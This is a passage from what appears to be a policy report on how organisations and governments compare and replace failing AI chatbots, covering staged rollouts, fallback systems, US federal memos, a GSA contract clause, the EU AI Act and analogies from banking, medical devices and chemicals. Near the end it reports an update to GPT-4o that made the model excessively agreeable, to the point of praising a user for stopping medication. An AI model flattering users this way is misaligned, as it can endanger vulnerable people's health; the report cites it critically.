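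After these tests, the city can run the new system alongside the old one. The new system receives a copy of each question residents ask, but only staff see its answers. The city can then see how the new system handles real questions, including misspelled and incomplete ones, but not how residents would react to the answers or what they would ask next. The copies contain personal details, so before the trial begins, the city has to settle how the new supplier will handle them.

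In a staged rollout, the city then assigns a small, randomly chosen share of residents to the new system. If the system handled 10% of eligibility questions, it would answer about 300 a month. At a 2% error rate, it would give six wrong answers, compared with 60 if everyone used it. The small share limits the damage but also the evidence, since the city can't reliably tell a 2% error rate from a 3% rate after a month with six errors. The city should therefore expect early stages to catch only obvious failures.

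Finally, the city should keep the repaired chatbot's prompt, settings and contract until the rollout is over so that it can switch back, and it should practise doing so at least once. If the maker plans to retire the old model during the rollout, the phone line may be the only fallback, and the city has to keep enough staff for it.

### What a small buyer or single user can do

Most organisations can't run a programme like this. The National Research Council intended its framework to be flexible enough that a user with few resources could consider every step, even if only briefly. Jacobs and colleagues also suggest that covering every component can matter more than studying any one of them in depth.

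A small charity could therefore collect about 30 real questions, including some that the old system got wrong, some in other languages and a few from people in distress. Testing each option on them, along with the repaired old system, might take an afternoon. Even if a system answers all 30 well, its true failure rate could be nearly 10%, but 30 questions will usually expose a system that fails a quarter of the time. Several charities with similar clients could share the questions and the results.

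The charity should also ask each supplier which base model the product uses and which harms the supplier has and hasn't tested for. If the supplier won't answer, the charity can treat those harms as data gaps.

Someone choosing a replacement chatbot for personal use can first test it with questions they already know the answers to. They can keep the old account for a while and check anything involving money, health or the law against an official source. They can also ask what job the old chatbot did for them. A person leaving an AI companion may have used it for company, for advice or to rehearse difficult conversations. Each use may call for a different replacement, and for some the best one may be another person.

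### Delay and interim limits

The American Cleaning Institute's objection to checks on replacements applies here too, because the faulty system keeps running in the meantime. Supporters of alternatives assessment share the concern. Jacobs and colleagues warn that few organisations will adopt a slow or expensive process, and that studying one component too deeply can lead to inaction. The European Commission recommends a related framework for designing new chemicals and materials. Larrea-Gallegos, Hofer and colleagues (2025) report in *Integrate & balance aspects for safe and sustainable innovation* that the Commission's research centre acknowledged in 2024 that the original version had been difficult to apply and that early stages needed a simpler one.

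That framework can save time by treating some hazards as *hard stops*, meaning that a candidate that does badly enough on one of them can be rejected immediately. A deployer can run its hard-stop tests first and do the expensive work only on the options that pass. For the city, leaking one resident's details to another would be an obvious hard stop. Rankings on general AI benchmarks are less suitable for this, because a score higher than a rival's may still be too low for the job.

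The main reply to the objection is that an operator can limit the faulty system during the assessment. The city's original chatbot gives 120 wrong eligibility answers a month. If the assessment takes two months and the city doesn't limit the chatbot, residents get 240 wrong answers. An immediate switch to a system with a 2% error rate would have produced 120, so the delay adds 120 wrong answers.

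Now suppose the city sends eligibility questions to the phone line, whose staff are wrong 2% of the time, and the filter that redirects these questions misses one in ten. The chatbot gives 12 wrong answers a month and the staff give 54, for a total of 132 over two months. The delay now leads to only 12 more wrong answers than an immediate switch.

An assessment is worthwhile if it prevents enough bad choices. If a hasty switch led to a system as bad as the original, and the city took a year to notice, residents would get 720 more wrong answers than from a system with a 2% error rate. Without the interim limit, the assessment would have to reduce the chance of such a mistake by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile, while a reduction of less than 2 points would be enough with the limit. These figures leave out staff costs and any difference in how much damage each error does.

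The council's framework also allows an organisation to temporarily adopt an alternative that reduces the original harm only slightly while better ones are being developed, as long as this fits the organisation's values. The temporary arrangement may become permanent once press coverage fades, so it needs an end date and someone responsible for meeting it.

Interim limits don't suit every case. If a system is putting lives at risk and people can manage without it for a few weeks, the deployer should switch it off first and compare replacements afterwards. But if the city's phone line had no spare staff, blocking eligibility questions would leave up to 3,000 questions a month unanswered. Some residents would instead ask a general-purpose chatbot that the city had never tested, and others would miss a payment they were entitled to. The city would have to compare that harm with the harm from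 120 wrong answers a month.

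## What procurement and oversight rules require when a system is replaced

A city that compares five options before replacing a chatbot does more than most rules require. Rules on AI often require an organisation to stop using a system that fails, or to test a new one, but they rarely require anyone to try the old and new systems on the same work. The closest requirements are in banking, medical devices and chemicals.

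Two 2025 memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, apply to most US federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* covers how they buy it. In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, added a contract clause on language models. The table compares the memos and the clause with the EU's AI Act, UK buying guidance, and rules from the three other fields.

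| Rule | Stop a failing system? | Test the replacement? | Compare the two? | If there is no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OMB memos | Yes, for high-impact uses | Yes, for high-impact uses; otherwise mostly where practicable | Only with "existing agency processes" | Waivers and small pilots |
| GSA clause | The government may suspend use at any time | The government may run its own tests | Not required, but the contractor should offer both models at once | Weaker duties if another company retires the model |
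| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | Temporary authorisation |
| UK guidance | No binding duty | Advised | No | Purchase without competition if nobody could have foreseen the urgency |
| US bank guidance (2011 text) | Restrict or reject a seriously flawed model | Yes | Yes, for a revised model | Limited use with extra controls |
| US medical device change plans | Makers may not release a change that fails | Yes | Yes, between versions of one product | Separate emergency process |
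| California's chemicals programme | The state can restrict the product after an analysis | Companies review existing evidence | Yes | The original stays on sale during the analysis |
| US review of ozone substitutes | The same law phases out the original | Makers submit safety data | Yes, with other substitutes | Makers may sell after 90 days without a decision |

### The federal memos

In its memo, OMB applies its strictest rules to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety or access to services. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum safety practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. The memo doesn't specify what should take over the work.

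If the replacement is also high-impact AI, the agency has to test it before deployment and write an impact assessment. A colleague who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment. The assessment describes the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes", which an agency could take to mean the AI system it is replacing or the paper forms it used before it had either system. The assessment also covers the possible harms of using or not using AI, so an agency can complete it without considering a rival system or a repaired version of the old one. An agency that replaces AI with staff does not have to do any of this, because the memo covers only AI.

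Agencies must also reassess a system after a "significant modification", which includes an update that makes earlier evaluations misleading. This requirement is hard to apply to a hosted model, because the agency may have to repeat its tests to learn whether the earlier results still hold.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or get in the way of critical operations. The officer has to justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. Waivers are a reasonable way to handle emergencies, because a delay can do more harm than an untested system. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them.

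The rules leave out some important systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had not designated its chatbots as high-impact, despite their use for patient records. Neither memo covers AI used as part of a national security system, such as Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

OMB's buying memo tells agencies to test the products they are offered "to the greatest extent practicable". After the purchase, agencies' own evaluations must use data that the supplier can't see and that resembles real use as closely as possible. The memo also encourages agencies to require suppliers to restore an earlier version if a new one falls below standard. Where practicable, agencies should periodically review a system's "comparative" effectiveness, but the memo doesn't specify what to compare it with. An agency could therefore follow both memos and still not know whether the new system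 makes fewer serious errors than the old one.

The policy of requiring agencies to have minimum practices in place before they use AI seems fairly durable. Both the Biden and Trump administrations set such requirements, and *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the approach to a decade of advocacy.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is due to follow. The clause covers contracts for products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts.

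Before a contractor withdraws or replaces a model, it must make "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to the successor while the old model is still running. The minimum overlap is 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one (Zava 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). If an agency runs 1,000 varied tasks a day through both models and the successor has no serious failures in 30 days, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate of 10 per 100,000 tasks. With no serious failures in 15 days, the limit is 20 per 100,000. The overlap is long enough to find common faults but too short to find rare ones.

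The clause is weaker when the contractor resells another company's model. The contractor then has five business days to pass on a retirement notice, and only has to use its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava cites a Claude Sonnet 4.5 model that Anthropic scheduled for retirement on 30 November 2026 with 61 days' notice. A reseller that took the full five business days would leave its customer about 54 days. OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation tools to close on the same day, so a customer who relied on them would have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a new model.

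A contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model less accurate, more biased or less well protected, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so an agency may have been using the worse model for much longer.

At the end of a contract, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights and backups, unless the government instructs otherwise in writing. This protects privacy, but it could destroy the version the agency would need if the replacement failed. The agency should delay at least some of the deletion until it has confirmed that the new system works.

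### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses, such as recruitment and deciding who gets public benefits, as high-risk. If a high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, its maker must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. A deployer with reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights must suspend it and inform the maker and the authorities.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

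Before selling a new high-risk system, the maker has to show that the system meets requirements for things such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. In many cases the maker does this assessment itself. The assessment compares the new system with these requirements, not with the old system, so a replacement can pass even if it makes more mistakes than the system it replaces. Using fixed requirements does at least stop small declines from adding up over several replacements.

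A *substantial modification* is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. It requires a new assessment, and whoever makes the change takes on the maker's legal duties. A company that puts a different model inside a high-risk recruitment tool could become responsible for the whole tool. This rule discourages careless replacements, but it could also discourage companies from fixing bad systems.

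The Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. So for a time, keeping an old system unchanged may involve fewer duties than replacing it with a safer one.

In exceptional cases, such as a threat to public security or to people's lives, authorities can authorise a system for a limited period while its maker finishes the assessment. If the need is urgent, police can start using a system before authorisation, but they have to apply without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it and discard the results.

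### UK buying guidance

The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advise departments to start with the problem they want to solve, not with a particular product. This is functional substitution, though the guidelines don't call it that. The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) adds that teams should know how to update a system and close it down securely. Neither document requires a department to compare a failing system with its replacement.

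The Procurement Act 2023 lets public bodies buy without competition in cases of extreme urgency that they did not cause and could not have foreseen. A sudden ban on a model might qualify, but a retirement announced months earlier probably would not, so a department that put off finding a replacement would still have to run a competition.

### How banks test a new model against the old one

Banks use statistical models to make decisions such as who gets a loan. A *challenger model* receives the same information as the model in use, but its predictions don't affect customers. The bank later compares both models' predictions with what happened.

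In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on model risk recommending that banks test the original and revised versions of a model against real outcomes. Under the guidance, a revised version that doesn't do better probably needs more work before it replaces the original. This comes closer than any of the AI rules above to requiring a comparison between the old system and its replacement. It was supervisory guidance rather than law, and regulators revised it in 2026.

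Even banks can't fully compare two models, because if the current model rejects an applicant the challenger would have accepted, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. As with COMPAS, the missing cases are those where the two models disagree. Some banks therefore accept a small random sample of applicants the model would normally reject.

A chatbot's answers don't have an outcome as clear as a repaid loan, so a deployer has to pay specialists to grade at least a sample. Agents are even harder to compare, because a deployer can't let both the current agent and its proposed replacement refund the same customer. The replacement has to work in a simulation or stop before it acts.

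### Change plans for medical AI

In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let makers get planned changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes each change, how the maker will test it, and the result it must achieve. In its guidance, the FDA also asks makers to compare the device with and without each change.

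Suppose software that looks for tumours in chest scans needs retraining for a new type of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95% of tumours on the new scanner and to miss no more tumours than the old version on existing scanners. The maker can release the retrained software without another application if it passes both tests; otherwise, the old version stays in use.

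A plan covers only versions of a single product, and the maker runs the tests. A hospital cannot use it to judge whether a rival product would be safer. It also gives existing makers an advantage, because they can update their products quickly while a newcomer has to go through a full review.

The maker of a general-purpose chatbot couldn't list every future change and use, but a deployer can still write a plan for its own application, specifying which errors would make it reject a new model.

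### Chemical rules that examine the replacement

California's Safer Consumer Products programme grew out of the draft rules that the American Cleaning Institute objected to in 2010. The state names a product that contains a chemical of concern, and manufacturers have to compare the chemical with alternatives in two stages. They first identify and screen the options, then examine the remaining ones in more detail, including their cost and life-cycle effects. The state can then accept the manufacturer's choice, ask for more information or restrict the product.

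The programme's rules took effect in October 2013, but the state did not finish naming its first product until July 2017. That product was children's foam sleeping mats containing either of two organophosphate flame retardants, which belong to the broad group that had replaced many PBDEs. In 2022 the legislature allowed the state to rely on existing studies and, in some cases, to act without waiting for manufacturers' analyses. The institute was right that the programme has been slow, but much of the delay came before any manufacturer had begun a comparison, so it is weak evidence that the comparisons take too long.

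The EPA's Significant New Alternatives Policy (SNAP) programme, running since 1994, reviews substitutes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A maker has to notify the EPA at least 90 days before selling a new substitute. The EPA compares the substitute's overall risk with that of other available options, and can accept it, reject it or limit its uses.

SNAP accepted hydrofluorocarbons, although they are greenhouse gases. In car air conditioners, replacing CFC-12 with the hydrofluorocarbon HFC-134a still helped both the ozone layer and the climate, because a kilogram of HFC-134a causes roughly an eighth as much warming over a century. The EPA later tried to move companies to better substitutes, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled in *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA* that the agency could not use the ozone law to make companies replace hydrofluorocarbons if they had already stopped using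 ozone-depleting chemicals. Congress passed a separate law to phase down hydrofluorocarbons in 2020. A replacement rule should therefore let regulators reconsider a choice when a better option appears.

SNAP also reviewed 1-bromopropane, the solvent that had caused nerve damage in workers. In 2007 the EPA accepted it for cleaning metal and electronics but proposed rejecting it in adhesives and aerosols, where workers would breathe in more of it. A buyer of AI could likewise approve a model for drafting letters but not for deciding claims.

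### A required comparison

The simplest reform would be for OMB to state that "existing agency processes" include the AI system an agency is replacing and any repaired version of it. Agencies must already write the assessment, so the extra work would mainly be running both systems on the same test cases, as in the benefits chatbot example.

A full comparison for every small update would be wasteful. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, from The Future Society, proposes thorough assessments for updates that add capabilities or features, and lighter checks or none for minor improvements. The Future Society studied 143 changelogs that five AI developers published between October 2023 and January 2025, and judged that 61% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while about 5% focused on improving safety. The 61% includes updates that only added features or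 made a model more widely available, so it doesn't measure how many updates caused harm.

The size of an update is also a poor guide to what it might break. The same post describes an apparently routine update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. CNN reported that the model told a user who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them, and OpenAI withdrew the update. A better threshold would depend on what the deployer uses the model for. A pharmacy that uses it for an advice line should compare versions even after a minor update, while a company that uses it to suggest meeting titles can probably skip the comparison.

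Trade groups that represent suppliers object that extra contract terms reduce choice. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) warned GSA that unnecessary burdens could drive companies out of the government market and leave the government less secure. BSA, a software industry group, said a draft of GSA's clause would limit access to the most advanced products. Both groups were objecting to a broad set of terms, not to a comparison rule. But their concern is reasonable, because a comparison is less useful when fewer suppliers take part.

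A comparison rule could also favor the existing supplier, because staff have refined their prompts for its system and a new supplier may not be able to afford the tests needed to fill its data gaps. The buyer can reduce this advantage by writing and paying for the tests, and by letting each supplier adapt the prompts to its own system. The rule should only require agencies to compare the systems and explain their choice, so that they can still choose a replacement with data gaps.

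A rule could let an agency switch systems first in an emergency and finish the comparison within, say, 60 days. The agency would need to keep the old system available for testing, or at least save its answers to the test questions.

### Shared test results

Agencies could learn much more about rare failures by combining their results. If ten agencies each run 6,000 similar tasks on the same model without a serious failure, each alone can put the upper limit on the model's serious failure rate at 50 per 100,000 tasks, while together they can put it at 5 per 100,000. This works only if they test the same version with similar instructions, so the shared record has to include the version and the instructions.

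OMB prohibits contract terms that stop agencies from sharing test results internally, and its memo on AI use tells agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance. A later memo requires suppliers to provide scores on accuracy and bias benchmarks, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The planned online library of buying advice is only for the executive branch, so a city or hospital could not use it.

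Publishing every test question would let suppliers train their models on the answers. Agencies could publish the results and a few examples, and keep the remaining questions secret. They should also not all choose the model with the best shared score, because one fault or sudden retirement would then affect every agency at once.

### Longer notice and tested fallbacks

More notice before a retirement would give deployers more time to test and, judging from Kim's GitHub data, probably reduces late migrations. But a customer who gets 180 days' notice and no access to the successor until the last week has only a week to compare the two models. Contracts should therefore guarantee a period when both models are available, in addition to a notice period. Keeping an old model running costs its maker money and uses computing capacity, which customers may end up paying for. Makers also need an exception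 for dangerous models, which a guaranteed overlap would keep in use.

A government order or security failure can remove a model overnight, too suddenly for advance notice to help. A deployer can prepare for this with a *pre-tested fallback*, an alternative it has already checked and can switch to at once. Suppose keeping one ready takes 15 days of staff time a year, and there is a 10% chance each year that the deployer will need it. The fallback is worthwhile if each use saves work and prevents harm equivalent to more than 150 days of staff time. A hospital could easily reach that figure, while a small firm that can do without its chatbot for a week may not.

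The fallback should use a different base model, preferably from a different company, so that one fault or order is less likely to affect both systems. The deployer also has to repeat its tests when the fallback changes. An open-weight model avoids some of these problems, because the maker can't alter or withdraw the deployer's copy. GSA's clause makes this option somewhat harder to use. Contractors don't have to pass down the clause's foreign-control requirements for models whose weights, code and training data are all public, but Will reports that this exception doesn't cover models with only public weights.
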